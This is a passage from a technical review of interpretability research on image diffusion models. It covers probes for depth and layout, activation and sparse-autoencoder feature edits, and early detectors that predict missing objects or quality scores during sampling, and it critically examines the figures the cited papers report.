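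Konovalova, Idrisov and colleagues (2025), in *Heeding the Inner Voice*, ran a depth estimator on $\hat{x}_0$ while training ControlNet, an add-on that lets a user specify the depth map or edges of a picture. They wanted to know partway through denoising whether the picture would match the user's map. An earlier method, ControlNet++, makes the same check on $\hat{x}_0$, but only over the last fifth of the noise levels (from 80% sampling progress). When Konovalova and colleagues extended the check to earlier steps, they got pictures with stray lines and distorted edges.

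They then compared two ways of predicting the finished picture's depth in Stable Diffusion 1.5. One was DPT, a standard depth estimator, applied to $\hat{x}_0$. The other was a small convolutional probe that takes the denoiser's activations and the noise level as inputs. In roughly the first 60% of the run, the earlier the step, the blurrier $\hat{x}_0$ was and the larger DPT's error. The probe's predictions stayed closer to the final depth map, especially early in the run.

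So removing the estimated noise first isn't enough to make an off-the-shelf estimator work well. But the comparison is still partly unfair, because DPT was trained on sharp pictures and the probe on activations from noisy ones. Guo and colleagues' comparison with BLIP-ITM has the same weakness. The probe here also has about 8.5 million weights, so we can learn less from it than from a linear probe about how the denoiser represents depth. As in Chen and colleagues' work, self-attention activations gave slightly better depth estimates than convolutional ones.

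Later readings can be less reliable than earlier ones. Konovalova and colleagues found that their probe's segmentation predictions became unreliable in the final denoising steps, and they left those steps out when training ControlNet for segmentation.

### Moving the object by editing activations

On their project page, Chen and colleagues point out that an accurate probe establishes only a correlation. The denoiser might compute depth as a by-product that has no effect on the picture. They tested this by changing the depth or foreground reading during generation while keeping the prompt and initial noise the same.

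For the foreground, the procedure was as follows.

1. Take the TRACER mask of the original picture and shift it by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, in random directions. The team made five shifted masks for each of the 371 test pictures.
2. Start generating the picture again, and stop as soon as the chosen self-attention layer has computed its activations $A$.
3. Apply the probe for that layer and step, and measure how far its prediction $p(A)$ is from the shifted mask $m'$. Keep the probe's weights frozen and compute the gradient of that error with respect to the activations:

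$$g = \frac{\partial\,\mathcal{L}\big(p(A),\,m'\big)}{\partial A}$$

4. Use the gradient to adjust $A$, repeating until the probe's prediction matches the shifted mask.
5. Put the edited activations back and let the denoiser continue. The later layers now work from the edited numbers, and the next latent carries the change into the following step.

The team did this in the nine self-attention layers of the enlarging half during the first five steps (up to 33%). For depth, they shifted the whole depth map, filled the gap with the values at its edge, and edited all 16 self-attention layers during the first three steps (up to 20%).

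The edited pictures mostly followed the new instructions. Across 1,855 edited pictures, five for each test picture, the median Dice between the shifted mask and TRACER's mask of the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 without intervention. The median depth error fell from 1.02 to 0.63.

Because the probe is linear, its gradient at each position is a multiple of its weights. The edit therefore pushes the activations along the direction the probe learned, though only roughly, because the optimiser, Adam, rescales each channel separately. This ties the result closely to that direction, and not to just any change that might move the object.

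The figure for no intervention is the overlap between the shifted mask and the original one, so it doesn't measure the effect of an equally large edit in a random direction. Such an edit might spoil the picture, but it would be unlikely to move the object to the chosen place, so the rise from 0.46 to 0.69 is good evidence that these activations affect the layout. It is weaker evidence that the denoiser normally uses this particular direction to set the layout.

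Edits made late in the denoising run couldn't move the object. Extending the foreground edits beyond five steps, or the depth edits beyond three, had almost no further effect.

Chen and colleagues also used the method to insert objects. They copied an object's depth into another part of the depth map, then made the copy smaller and more distant. A second object appeared in the right place and receded as they increased its depth, sometimes going out of focus as distant objects do in photographs. They prepared these depth maps by hand for a few pictures and gave no success rate.

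### The bottleneck as a place to edit

Researchers had edited a U-Net's activations before this experiment. *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) showed that adding a suitable vector to the bottleneck activations changes an attribute of the picture, such as whether a person is smiling. The bottleneck, also called h-space, is the smallest grid in the middle of the network. The paper used models that each produce one kind of picture, such as faces or churches.

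Their method edits only half of each sampling step. In DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise, a step is

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\varepsilon_\theta$$

The first term is the clean-image estimate, and the second adds back a smaller amount of noise. If an edit changes the noise estimate by $\delta$, the first term changes by $-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}\;\delta$ and the second by $+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\delta$. When steps are small, $\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ is close to $\bar\alpha_t$, so the changes nearly cancel. Kwon and colleagues avoid this by using the edited activations for $\hat{x}_0$ and the original ones for the noise term. They call this the asymmetric reverse process.

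They claimed that in this space the same vector has the same effect on different pictures, a longer vector has a stronger effect, edits don't ruin image quality, and one vector works across different steps. These properties would make the bottleneck a natural place for a simple probe. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) looks for useful vectors there without labels.

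However, according to *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), the bottleneck's activations over all the steps determine most of the high-level content but don't completely specify the image. A U-Net also has skip connections, which carry activations from the shrinking half straight to the enlarging half. Chen and colleagues' depth errors are consistent with this. On an 8×8 grid, each position covers 64×64 pixels, which may be enough to register a smile but is coarse for recording a chair's position.

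In *Decoding Diffusion*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) used the bottleneck to study what a model associates with different prompts. They used ChatGPT-4 to generate descriptions of men and women in ten professions, removed the words that revealed gender, and measured how far the bottleneck vector moved. They took the vectors from the first step of a fast version of the model that finishes in two to six steps, compared only vectors from the same seed, and averaged the results over seeds.

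For "pilot", the neutral prompt's vector was closer to the male prompt's vector than to the female one's, and CLIP classified 1.67% of the pictures from neutral prompts as showing women. For "teacher", the two distances were almost equal, and the share was 58.33%. Across the ten professions, the rankings by distance and by share of women had a Spearman correlation of about −0.83. "Doctor" was one exception, since 45% of its pictures showed women even though the neutral vector was closer to the male one.

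These vectors predict a prompt's average tendency across seeds, not whether a particular seed will produce a man or a woman. The text encoding alone might predict that tendency just as well, because only the prompt varies. A vector trained for one attribute may work throughout a run, but Zeng and colleagues found the raw bottleneck activations noisy and inconsistent from one step to the next.

### Transformer denoisers

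Newer denoisers have no bottleneck layer to read activations from. FLUX, for example, keeps 1,024 image positions with 3,072 numbers at each through all 57 of its blocks, so a researcher has to use trial and error to choose which layers to read.

Konovalova and colleagues trained depth probes on Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX, and the older U-Nets. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the probe's error stayed fairly steady from the early steps to the middle of the run, while the depth estimator that read $\hat{x}_0$ was most reliable near the end. A probe that used five layers did almost as well as one ten times larger that used every layer. These results are the closest match in a transformer to the early depth reading in Stable Diffusion v1.4, although these probes have 8 to 10 million weights and are not linear.

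The team also has indirect evidence that the depth information the probe reads affects the finished picture. They froze the probe and trained ControlNet so that the depth read from intermediate activations would match the user's depth map. On FLUX, this alone reduced the depth error of the finished pictures from 33.1 to 32.1 as measured by DPT, and from 33.9 to 28.9 as measured by Depth Anything V2, which was not used in the training. (These errors are on a different scale from those of Chen and colleagues.) The second measurement matters because the probe was trained on DPT's labels, so ControlNet might have learned to make pictures that score well with DPT without following the user's map more closely.

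Using a probe to steer pictures during generation worked less well. The researchers tried this with edge maps, adding a correction to the noise estimate to move the probe's reading towards the target. The pictures still followed the edges poorly. Even when limited to the first half of sampling, the correction increased the time for one picture from about 30 seconds to 1 minute 47 seconds.

*MMDiff* (Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht, 2026) recovered depth, foreground objects and segmentation from a frozen FLUX.1-dev. Its decoders total about 36 million weights and combine activations from four layers, taken roughly 22%, 48%, 74% and 100% of the way through denoising. On 200 generated pictures, the depth error was 0.229 against Depth Anything V2's labels. An earlier method based on Stable Diffusion's U-Net had an error of 0.441, but on pictures from its own generator.

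To see what the extra steps contributed, Akarken and colleagues added noise to real photographs of rooms. Depth error was 0.700 with activations from the last point alone and 0.370 with all four. The earlier activations evidently help, but the team didn't report results for a decoder given only the 22% point, so the result doesn't show how well depth can be predicted at that stage. The paper is also inconsistent about what the early steps contribute, describing it as coarse layout in the main text but as fine detail in an appendix figure caption.

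Other work on transformers can help in choosing which layers to probe. *Seg4Diff* (2025) compares how well different layers separate the objects in a picture, and finds that layer 9 does this well in both Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, as do layers 12 and 17 in FLUX.1-dev. *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (2026) uses probes to study how activations change from layer to layer in the research models DiT and SiT, and warns of a gap between these and larger models such as FLUX and Qwen-Image. *DifFRACT* (2026) does intervene on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, but on sparse features.

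Depth can therefore be read from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, and in Stable Diffusion 3.5 a convolutional probe can read it early. None of these transformer studies repeats the rest of the 2023 experiment, which trained a linear depth probe for each layer and step, tried the same probe on a randomised network, and moved the object with an edit along the probe's direction. Konovalova and colleagues used FLUX.2 only as a rival image generator and didn't probe it. Their study and that of Akarken and colleagues together covered depth, edges, segmentation and foreground objects, but not body pose.

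## Predicting layout at the first step with sparse autoencoders

A linear probe can only find an attribute that someone has chosen and labelled. Chen and colleagues looked for depth and foreground because MiDaS and TRACER could label them. They would have needed new labels and new probes to look for palm trees. A sparse autoencoder instead splits activations into thousands of features without labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

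*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) used such features to predict roughly where objects would appear in a Stable Diffusion v1.4 image. The prediction was possible during the first of 50 denoising steps, when the latent was still pure noise.

### Splitting an activation into features

Sparse autoencoders assume the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents many more features than it has channels, each as its own direction in activation space. The directions can overlap without much confusion because only a few features are present at any one position. If the hypothesis holds, each direction may stand for something a person would recognise, but a single channel means little on its own because it contributes to many directions.

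A TopK sparse autoencoder searches for those directions. Let $x$ be the activation at one position, here 1,280 numbers. The encoder and decoder are

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x-b))\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b$$

The encoder computes 5,120 scores, four times as many as there are numbers in $x$. ReLU replaces the negative scores with zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero. Tinaz and colleagues tried $k=10$ and $k=20$. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few scores that remain. If $f_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{dec}$, the result is

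$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i f_i$$

with at most $k$ terms in the sum. The column $f_i$ is a concept vector. It is a direction in the same space as the activation, and $z_i$ measures how much of it this activation contains.

Training adjusts $W_{enc}$, $W_{dec}$ and $b$ to reduce the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Because the autoencoder can use only $k$ vectors at each position, it reconstructs $x$ best with vectors that are useful in many pictures. Many of these vectors match objects or materials, but a match isn't guaranteed. Some features stop firing during training, so a second, smaller loss term trains those that have been inactive longest to reproduce the remaining error.

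Tinaz and colleagues took activations from three cross-attention blocks: the bottleneck and its nearest neighbours in the shrinking and enlarging halves of the U-Net. Each block adds an update to its input, and the team stored only this update to isolate the block's contribution. The bottleneck has an 8×8 grid of positions, and the other two blocks have 16×16 grids.

They stored these updates for 200,000 prompts at the first, middle and last steps. (Tinaz and colleagues give the number as 1.5 million in an earlier version of the paper.) Classifier-free guidance runs the denoiser twice at each step, with the prompt and without it, and they stored the updates from both runs. They trained a separate autoencoder for each combination of block, step and prompt condition, so features from different steps are not directly comparable. Training each one took an hour or less on a single graphics card.

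The features leave out much of what the blocks compute. With $k=20$ and the prompt present, the autoencoders' reconstructions captured between 60.5% and 65.3% of the variance in the activations at the first step, and between 44.8% and 57.3% at the last.

### Giving the features names

To name the features, the researchers generated pictures from another 40,000 prompts and ran three vision models on the finished pictures. RAM lists the objects in a picture, Grounding DINO draws a box around each one, and SAM traces its outline. Each feature has an activation map, which records how strongly it fired at each position. The researchers rescaled this map to between 0 and 1 and marked every position above 0.1. If the marked area and the area inside an object's outline had an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5, the feature received that object's name.

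A feature can have several names. One has only "tree", while another has "lawn", "grass", "golf course" and "football field". To summarise each list, the team averaged the names' vectors from Word2Vec, an older language model that gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts.

The resulting dictionary links each feature to objects in the finished image, even when the feature comes from the first step. For example, a feature is labeled "tree" because, when the image was still pure noise, it fired at positions where a tree later appeared.

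### Men, dirt and palm trees

Tinaz and colleagues illustrate the prediction with the prompt "Several men walking on the dirt with palm trees in the background".

1. Give the denoiser the initial noise and the prompt, and store the update from one of the three blocks.
2. Encode the update at every position and keep the features that fire most strongly there.
3. Look up those features in the dictionary and combine their word vectors. The result is a coarse map of the picture with one word vector at each position.
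4. Take a noun from the prompt, such as "trees", and measure the cosine similarity between its word vector and the vector at each position.
5. Mark the positions where the similarity exceeds a fixed threshold. They form the predicted mask for the trees.
6. Repeat the last two steps for "men" and "dirt".

The sampler then finishes the picture, and the researchers compare each predicted mask with the outline their vision models find in it. In this example, the masks show the general positions of the men, the dirt and the trees, even though the clean-image estimate from the same step shows nothing recognisable.

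Tinaz and colleagues say that the layout appears before the first step is completed. The features come from inside the first denoiser call, before the sampler has updated the latent. To read the bottleneck, one doesn't even need to wait for the whole call, because the enlarging half of the network runs afterwards. (On the scale of sampling progress, an activation from the first of 50 steps counts as 2%.)

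With DDIM as the sampler, the initial noise and the prompt already determine the finished picture, so predicting the layout from pure noise is possible in principle. The claim here is that after only part of one denoiser call, a dictionary and a threshold can recover some of the layout.

### An overlap of 0.26

On 5,000 new prompts, bottleneck features at the first step predicted the objects' masks with a mean IoU of about 0.26. Accuracy rose by the middle of the run and then levelled off.

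The block in the denoiser's enlarging half generally gave the best masks and the bottleneck gave the worst, which the researchers attribute to the bottleneck's coarser grid. Features from the denoiser call with the prompt gave better masks than features from the call without it. At the last step, the predicted masks were often more accurate than the labels, so errors in the labels limit the measured score. In one picture of a church, the mask from a late step left out the doors and windows, presumably because more specific features fired there by then.

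An IoU of 0.26 is a loose match. Two squares of equal size have this IoU when one is shifted by about 36% of its width both sideways and vertically. The equivalent Dice coefficient is 0.41, slightly below the 0.46 for Chen and colleagues' deliberately shifted masks. The comparison is only rough because their pictures each had one prominent and usually large object.

Some of the inaccuracy comes from the grid, because each bottleneck position covers 64×64 pixels. If the predicted mask consists of whole grid squares, and a 64×64-pixel object is centered where four of them meet, the best possible mask has an IoU of 0.25. Thin or small objects such as palm trunks will score badly at this resolution.

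Tinaz and colleagues report no baseline for these scores, and a simple guess might come close to 0.26. If the whole picture were the prediction for every noun, the IoU would equal the share of the picture that the object covers, so an object covering a quarter of the picture would score 0.25. An average mask for each noun would be a better guess, because it would capture typical positions, such as sky at the top, grass at the bottom and a person near the centre.

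The method also gets a lot of help from the prompt, which supplies the nouns. The researchers kept only the nouns that their vision models detected in the finished picture, so the method never has to predict whether the palm trees will appear, only where. The score therefore measures how well the features predict where objects will be, and gives little evidence of whether they predict which objects will appear.

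Some features may also encode typical positions directly. At both the first and last steps, the researchers found features that fire only in a particular corner or along a particular edge, whatever the picture contains. They suspect that the autoencoder falls back on these when it can't find $k$ meaningful features. A feature that always fires along the top edge could match the sky well enough in some pictures to be labeled "sky". It would then help predict the sky correctly in many other pictures, even though it contains no information about them.

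At the first step, Tinaz and colleagues could still extract a coarse layout from the features computed without the prompt, though less accurately. The denoiser call that produces these features receives only noise, an empty prompt and the step number, so the prompt can't have supplied the layout information through the activations. That information came either from the noise or from the usual positions of the named objects.

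An easy way to separate typical layout from layout specific to one seed is to score each predicted mask against a second picture made from the same prompt with a different seed. Typical positions carry over to the second picture, but anything the features picked up from the first seed's noise does not. If the IoU fell from 0.26 to, say, 0.24, most of the early prediction would come from the prompt and the model's typical placements. A fall to 0.10 would be good evidence that the first denoiser call already reveals the layout of this particular picture. Without that comparison, the first-step masks are suggestive, but it is unclear how much of their IoU reflects the particular picture.

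### Confining an object to one quadrant

Tinaz and colleagues also edited the features during generation, to see whether they affect the picture. For layout, they chose an object and tried to confine it to one quarter of the frame, for example an apple to the bottom right. Let $S$ be the set of grid positions in that quarter, $C_o$ the set of features whose labels include the object, and $\Delta[i,j]$ the bottleneck's update at position $(i,j)$. The edited update is

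$$\tilde\Delta[i,j] = \begin{cases}\Delta[i,j] + \beta \sum_{c\in C_o} f_c & \text{if } (i,j)\in S\\[4pt] \Delta[i,j] - \sum_{c\in C_o} f_c & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the edit, and the team scaled it at each position by the size of the feature scores there. They edited the update directly because decoding the edited scores would have added the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

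This formula is only approximately equivalent to setting the object's scores to $\beta$ inside the quarter and to zero outside, though the paper describes the two as equivalent. Setting a score to zero would require subtracting the concept vector multiplied by its current score, but the formula subtracts the vector once, whatever the score is. Since $\beta$ was 4,000 in the early edits, nearly all of the change came from adding the object where it was wanted.

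For style, the team added a single concept vector at every position. They picked features that fired strongly on cartoons, beaches and paintings.

Tinaz and colleagues applied both kinds of edit in three separate parts of the run. The early edits covered the first 40% of sampling, much longer than the single step used for the earliest prediction. They reused the first-step autoencoder throughout and report that it still worked at the nearby steps.

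| Sampling progress during the edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Picture closer to target style | Gain in CLIP similarity to the style | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40% | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| 40–80% | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| 80–100% | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, here the pictures before and after the style edit, with 0 meaning identical. (The paper's prose swaps the early and late style percentages, and the values above follow its table.)

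The layout test used ten common objects, such as a dog, a book and a banana, with all four quarters of the image as targets. A segmentation model called CLIPSeg scored how likely each pixel was to belong to the object, and an edit counted as successful if the centre of mass of those scores fell in the target quarter. An edit with no effect would succeed exactly 25% of the time, because the unchanged object lies in one of the four quarters. The early result of 80% is far above that. However, the test doesn't check whether a second copy of the object remains elsewhere.

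Layout edits made after the first 40% of the run mostly failed. When the researchers tried to move a large book to the top left, for example, the book stayed where it was and a teacup already in the top left turned into another book. Edits in the last fifth of the run changed only small details.

The style edits worked best in the middle of the run, when they gave pictures a cartoon look or a sandy texture and left the objects in place. Early style edits rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style, which fits the high LPIPS. Late edits changed only fine texture.

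The late success rate of 78% doesn't necessarily contradict that, because the team counted any rise in CLIP similarity as a success, however small. An edit that changed the similarity at random would succeed about half the time. The average gain, which shows the difference more clearly, was about three times as large in the middle of the run as at either end.

The team used $\beta=4{,}000$ for the early layout edits, 400 for the middle ones and 1,000 for the late ones, so the rows differ in edit strength as well as timing. The middle edits already visibly distorted the pictures without moving the objects, so stronger edits would probably have failed too. Chen and colleagues had found a similar limit with their late edits.

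The 80% should be interpreted cautiously because the edit needed a very large value early on. The researchers suspect that information bypasses the edit through the U-Net's skip connections and through the denoiser call without the prompt, so the edit has to be large enough to outweigh it. The result shows that adding large amounts of these concept vectors can put an object in a chosen place, but it is less clear whether the denoiser uses ordinary amounts of them to decide where the object goes.

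### SDXL Turbo and one set of features for every step

The practice of training on block updates came from *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024), which studied SDXL Turbo generating images in one step. The researchers stored the updates of four cross-attention blocks for 1.5 million prompts, which gave 384 million activation vectors per block, and trained one autoencoder for each block. Their best autoencoders allowed 160 active features at each position, many more than the 10 or 20 that Tinaz and colleagues allowed.

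A one-step model calls the denoiser only once, so its features can't show how a layout develops over a run. But the autoencoders also worked without further training on SDXL Turbo's four-step process and on ordinary SDXL with 20 steps, and the explained variance stayed high throughout. Active features overlapped strongly from one step to the next, and the set of active features soon stabilized. This suggests that a single dictionary could follow an object through the whole run, which the separate autoencoders of Tinaz and colleagues can't do directly.

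Surkov and colleagues measured the effect of features by moving them from one picture to another. They ran the model twice with the same noise and nearly the same prompt, for example with "pig" in one and "bunny" in the other. A segmentation model located each animal. They then added the strongest features from the pig's area to the bunny's run and subtracted some of the bunny's own features, which produced an animal with traits of both. They repeated this for nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 hand-checked pairs of prompts for each. Sparse features allowed finer control over the mixture than individual neurons or copying whole activations did.

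The four blocks had partly different functions. One was the most effective for adding, removing or changing objects, and another for changing colour, background or style. Tinaz and colleagues found no such specialisation for layout, which they could predict from all three of their blocks. The findings are compatible, because a block can contain information about the layout without influencing it much. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) uses the SDXL Turbo method to remove unwanted concepts from a model.

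### What a feature stands for

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) asked which kinds of object the features distinguish. They added noise to existing photographs and ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them with an empty prompt. They averaged the activations over all positions before training the autoencoders, so their features describe the whole picture and can't show where things are in it.

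For each of the most active features, they took the ten photographs that activated it most strongly and checked whether these belonged to the same class. They used the standard deviation of the class numbers as the measure, and treated lower values as a sign of a purer feature. The measure is crude because the classes are numbered in an arbitrary order, so class 3 need not be more like class 4 than like class 30. It does fall to zero when all ten photographs belong to the same class.

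The best layer depended on the task. For cat and dog breeds, features from a block in the enlarging half were purest, scoring 8.59 against 9.48 for the bottleneck (lower is purer). For the broader object classes of Caltech-101, the bottleneck was far better, at 9.35 against 21.33. On the pet photographs, many bottleneck features grouped animals in similar positions in the frame, regardless of breed. This is consistent with how Tinaz and colleagues used the bottleneck to control layout.

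Purity also depended on the amount of noise. On Caltech-101, the bottleneck features were purest, at 8.17, with the noise found at 80% sampling progress, compared with 16.65 at the 50% noise level. Kim and colleagues tested no noisier inputs, so their results don't show how well features identify objects in the first half of a run, where Tinaz and colleagues made their most striking predictions.

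They also looked at DiT, the transformer denoiser of Peebles and Xie. A small classifier identified pet breeds from its middle layers with 88.6% accuracy, the same as from the best U-Net layer. But when the researchers plotted the main directions of variation across each picture, the U-Net's maps showed clear regions and DiT's did not. Tinaz and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to transformers because the training objective is the same, but this difference complicates that expectation. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues trained autoencoders across the steps of diffusion transformers, in a framework called TIDE, and found features for three-dimensional structure and object class. So diffusion transformers probably contain spatial information, but turning it into a map may require a different method.

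All of these projects train first, then name each feature by looking at what makes it fire. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *CASL* that this is unreliable for pictures. A smile changes the cheeks and eyes as well as the mouth, so a feature that fires on smiling faces may respond to any of these. They first train a sparse autoencoder on the bottleneck activations without labels. Then, for a concept they choose, such as "smiling", they use 1,000 real images to learn a linear map from the feature scores to a change in the activations that adds the concept. They associate smiling with the features that have the largest weights in that map.

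To test the selection, He and colleagues changed only those features and divided the average change in a classifier's score for the chosen attribute by the average change in its scores for other attributes. The ratio was 4.47 for smiling, compared with 3.36 for the best rival editing method and 3.20 for the bottleneck edits of Kwon and colleagues. For a big nose, youth and beards, the lead over the best rival was at most 0.13, and the ratios varied widely from picture to picture.

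The experiments tested editing rather than prediction, using models that each generate one kind of picture, such as faces, churches or animals. The extra supervision makes a feature's name more trustworthy, but the researcher has to choose the attribute in advance, as with a linear probe.

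## Predicting missing objects and quality scores early in sampling

Tinaz and colleagues predicted where an object would be, but not whether it would appear. Image generators often leave out objects named in the prompt. In *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) gave Stable Diffusion 2 prompts that named four objects, and only 30.61% of the pictures contained all four. The usual remedy is to try another seed, which is slow if every attempt must run to the end. If a probe predicts the omission early, the user can stop and start again. With a probe that predicts the picture's overall score, the user can also start several seeds and finish only the one with the highest predicted score.

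### A scattered map for "bird"

A U-Net produces cross-attention maps in many layers, on grids from 64×64 down to 8×8. Researchers combine the maps for a given token into a single 64×64 map.

The attention weights in these maps determine how much each word contributes to each position. If every position in one patch puts 60% of its attention on "bird", the layer adds mostly the value vector for "bird" throughout the patch, and the patch can start to develop into a bird. If the word gets only 3% of the attention everywhere, other words outweigh it at every position, and the layer does little to turn any region into a bird. After rescaling for display, such a map looks scattered because its highest values are hardly above the rest.

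Cui and colleagues show this with a long prompt that includes a bouquet of roses on a doily and a marble bird by a stucco wall. Early in the run, the map for "bird" was much more scattered than the maps for other words, and the bird came out badly in the finished picture. They also compared two prompts in FLUX at step 5 of 25. When the prompt described a woman with bananas on top of her hat, the map for each object was concentrated, and all the objects appeared. When it described a child surrounded by building blocks, the map for the blocks was scattered, and the picture had no blocks.

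Cui and colleagues found that when an object gets the wrong attribute, such as the wrong colour, the attention map for the attribute word spreads out. When the picture has too few of an object, the attention typically collapses onto one region, and when it has too many, the attention often breaks up into several weak spots. So a concentrated map isn't always a good sign. A simple measure of spread would also wrongly flag words like "wall" or "sky", whose maps should cover a large area, but a trained probe can learn both kinds of exception.

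These are individual pictures, so we can't infer from them how often a scattered map precedes a missing object. But there is some evidence that the maps affect the result. Attend-and-Excite (Chefer et al., 2023) adjusts the latent during sampling to strengthen the map of the most neglected object. Betti and colleagues report that, given prompts naming five objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew at least four of them in 11.68% of pictures without Attend-and-Excite and 28.01% with it.

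### HEaD

In *Optimizing Resource Consumption in Diffusion Models through Hallucination Early Detection*, Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2024) built a detector called HEaD for prompts with two objects, such as a dolphin and a bench. They paired 75 animals with 12 objects and used Stable Diffusion 2 to generate 12 pictures of each pair, each from a different seed and with 50 steps. OWLv2, which can detect any object a user names, then labelled each object as present or missing. Both objects appeared in 59% of the pictures, and in at least one picture of every pair, so these failures depended heavily on the seed.

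HEaD checks one object at a time, using the object's attention map and the decoded clean-image estimate (which the paper calls the "Predicted Final Image"). A small convolutional network processes the map, and a larger ResNet or vision transformer processes the estimate. A final layer combines their outputs to predict whether the object will appear. If HEaD predicts that either object will be missing, the run stops and a new one begins with a different seed.

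An earlier check saves more time on each rejected run, but both inputs, the attention map and the clean-image estimate, are less clear. The best compromise was step 8 (16% of the way through sampling), where the version with the vision transformer cut the average time to get a complete picture by 12.66%. By step 40 (80%), the check added more time than it saved. A version that used only the attention map did best at step 10, saving 6.65%, compared with about 10% for the versions that also used the clean-image estimate.

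### HEaD+

The 2026 version, HEaD+, uses more realistic prompts and adds a third input, the CLIP text vector for the object's name. Betti and colleagues trained it on a dataset of about 45,000 pictures, made from 4,100 prompts naming up to seven objects, with 11 seeds per prompt. To check one object, HEaD+ does the following.

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the decoded clean-image estimate into a sequence of feature vectors.
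2. HEaD+ adds the vector for the object's name to that sequence. Self-attention then compares the name with each part of the estimate.
3. Cross-attention brings in features from the object's attention map.
4. After 12 rounds of this, a classifier takes the output at the name's position and predicts whether the object will be present or missing.

The team trained a separate detector for each step. The table compares some of these detectors with the older HEaD on the same data.

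| Detector | Step of 50 | Missing objects caught | Present objects passed | Estimated time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEaD+ | 5 | 50.2% | 90.2% | 37.7% |
| HEaD+ | 8 | 56.9% | 91.1% | 36.4% |
| HEaD+ | 16 | 64.4% | 93.6% | 30.0% |
| HEaD+ | 25 | 77.0% | 93.4% | 14.2% |
| HEaD | 8 | 43.7% | 85.7% | 11.6% |
| HEaD | 25 | 52.2% | 88.0% | −11.7% |

At step 5, HEaD+ detects only half of the missing objects. It also wrongly flags about one in ten present objects as missing, and a single flag stops the run. If the errors are independent, a complete picture of four objects has a probability of $0.902^4 \approx 0.66$ of passing, so the check discards about a third of such pictures. Checking this early still saves the most time in theory, because a stopped run takes only a tenth as long as a full one.

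The time savings come from a simulation. Let $p$ be the share of pictures that are complete, $t$ the share of the run finished at the check, $a$ the chance that the detector passes a complete picture, and $c$ the chance that it stops an incomplete one. The published code amounts to

$$\frac{\text{time with the detector}}{\text{time without it}} = \frac{1-(1-p)\,c\,(1-t)}{a}$$

With four objects and $p = 0.306$, the formula gives a saving of 37.5% at step 5, which matches the table.

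The code makes two doubtful assumptions that bias the result in opposite directions. It calculates $c$ as if all four objects had an independent 50% chance of triggering a correct stop, even when only one of them is missing. This makes $c$ 0.94, when it should be about 0.63 for a picture with one missing object. The code also counts the full running time for a good picture that the detector stops by mistake, although that run ended early too. With both corrected, the saving at step 5 is about 23% if incomplete pictures lack one object and about 38% if they lack two. The reported figure is therefore plausible if two objects are missing but too high if only one is. The simulation also leaves out the detector's own running time.

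Betti and colleagues tested HEaD+ by generating pictures from the five-object prompts on which Attend-and-Excite reached 28.01%. They checked each picture halfway through sampling and allowed up to five attempts. HEaD+ raised the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures with at least four objects from 11.68% to 19.53%, even though its detector was trained on Stable Diffusion 2. If every prompt were equally hard, five independent attempts would include at least one such picture 46% of the time, so the detector finds only some of the good seeds. The detector also raised the share for PixArt-α, a transformer model, from 42.80% to 51.65%.

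To find out which inputs mattered, the team removed them one at a time at step 25. The full detector caught 76.95% of missing objects. It caught 74.84% without the attention map, 62.35% without the clean-image estimate, and 33.72% without the object's name. The last two drops are smaller in the paper's text than in its table. Halfway through the run, the attention map adds little to the clean-image estimate. It may matter more at step 5, when the estimate is blurrier, but the team ran this comparison only at step 25.

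The large effect of the name has two possible explanations. The name identifies which object to look for in the estimate, but the detector could also use it to learn that some objects go missing more often than others, regardless of the picture. Testing a detector that receives only the name would show how much of the accuracy comes from these differences in frequency.

HEaD+ can also check positions. A version of the same network predicts the centre of each object, and the run restarts if the network predicts, for example, that the cat will be on the wrong side of the dog. On prompts with two objects and one spatial relation, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both objects in the right arrangement 19.2% of the time. Checking only for missing objects hardly changed this (20.0%), but checking positions as well raised it to 33.8%.

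### Diffusion Probe: quality scores from attention maps

A detector for missing objects needs a list of objects and predicts whether each one will appear. Cui and colleagues instead predict a single ImageReward score for the whole picture.

The probe takes as input the step number and attention maps from ten layers of the denoiser. In SDXL these are the last ten blocks of the downsampling half, and in FLUX they are ten consecutive blocks in the middle. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual scores. The results below are for step 5 of 25 (20%), on captions not used in training.

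| Generator | Spearman correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| FLUX | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.69 | 0.84 |

The paper's introduction claims correlations above 0.8, but the highest in its results is 0.79, for FLUX. The wide range of scores in the test set tends to raise these correlations.

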